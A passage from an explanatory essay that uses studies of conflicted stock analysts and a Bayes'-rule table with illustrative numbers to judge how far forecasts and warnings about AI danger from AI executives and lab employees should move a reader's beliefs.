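Hsiou-wei Lin and Maureen McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, compared underwriters' analysts with independent analysts when listed companies sold more shares. The underwriters' analysts made more positive recommendations and predicted faster long-term growth, but their earnings forecasts were not generally higher. One likely reason is that anyone can check an earnings forecast within a year or so. Investors seem to have partly allowed for the more positive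 recommendations. Share prices fell further when an underwriter's analyst said "hold" than when an independent one did, perhaps because investors took the underwriter's "hold" to mean "sell".

If AI executives behave like those analysts, their near-term dates should be less biased than their vague claims about distant outcomes. This roughly matches 2024 and 2025, when the executives gave dates close to Kokotajlo's but described risk quite differently. A reader could adjust for bias in Altman's remark that a good future "is not guaranteed", as investors did with analysts' "hold" ratings.

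Roni Michaely and Kent Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, looked at 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. Share prices rose by 2.7% when an underwriter's analyst recommended buying and by 4.4% when another bank's analyst did. Investors had discounted the underwriters' advice, but not by enough, because the shares they recommended also did worse afterwards. The underwriters' analysts did better with companies their banks hadn't underwritten, so a lack of skill alone doesn't explain the difference. Selection is harder to rule out, because a company might well choose the bank whose analyst already likes it most, and that analyst would then look biased even if their opinion hadn't changed.

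In *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003), Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik followed the careers of about 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerage firms from 1983 to 2000. Accurate analysts were more likely to move to a prestigious firm. Among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus were also more likely to make such a move. Moves depended less on accuracy and more on optimism for analysts covering companies that their own firm had underwritten.

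This study is the clearest evidence that people can get promoted because they are optimistic. Nobody has done the same study at AI companies, where some anecdotes fit this pattern and others don't. For example, OpenAI promoted Joshua Achiam a few months after he publicly criticised it.

The comparison with stock analysts has serious limits. They make thousands of forecasts and get results every quarter, so economists can measure who was too optimistic. Nobody can do that yet for forecasts of superintelligence. A bank nearly always gains from optimism, while an AI company can gain from both boasts and warnings. The independent analysts had mostly never worked for the companies they rated, so they are a poor match for former AI lab employees.

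### How far should a warning move a reader?

A warning is stronger evidence of danger when the speaker would be much more likely to give it if the danger were real than if it weren't. Under *Bayes' rule*, the reader gets the new odds of danger by multiplying the old odds by the chance of hearing the warning if there is a danger, then dividing by the chance of hearing it if there isn't.

The numbers in this example are invented. A reader initially sees a 20% chance that AI will pose a serious danger in the next five years, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Someone at an AI company then warns that it will.

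| Who gives the warning | Chance of a warning if there is a danger | Chance of a warning if there isn't | Ratio | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone it harms | 40% | 5% | 8 | 67% |
| Someone it harms, but who worries easily | 40% | 20% | 2 | 33% |
| Someone it helps | 80% | 40% | 2 | 33% |
| Someone it may harm or help, at even odds | 60% | 22.5% | 2.7 | 40% |

In the top row, the warning raises the odds from 0.25 to 2, which is a probability of 67%. It is strong evidence because few people would make a sacrifice to give it without a good reason. But the sacrifice shows only that the speaker is sincere. People who are sincerely wrong make it too, and if they are common, as in the second row, a warning that required a sacrifice is no stronger evidence than a self-serving one.

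The bottom row shows the usual situation with a chief executive. The answer is much closer to 33% than to 67%, because people who gain from warnings give more of them, so a warning is evidence that the speaker gains. With these numbers, there is an 80% chance that someone who gives a warning benefits from it.

Silence can also be informative. If someone who would gain from giving a warning doesn't give one, the reader's estimate should fall from 20% to about 8%. If speaking would have harmed that person, the estimate should fall only to about 14%.

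A person's place in the table can change. When Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's agreement in 2024, he expected to lose most of his family's wealth, so the warnings he gave then belong near the top. By 2026, giving warnings was his job, so the fact that he was still giving them was weaker evidence, though his arguments might be just as good or better. Hubinger gave his estimate at a very inconvenient time, weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. But people who choose to work on alignment probably worry more than most, so he belongs somewhere between the first two rows. Amodei fits the bottom row because his warnings might frighten customers or advertise the product.

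Counting warnings can also mislead. Two independent warnings like the one in the top row would raise the reader's estimate from 20% to 94%, but warnings from two colleagues who have read the same internal memo count as closer to one than two. And if 100 employees each have a 5% chance of giving a warning when nothing is wrong, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. A headline about one worried insider should therefore barely change the estimate of a reader who doesn't know how many colleagues disagree.
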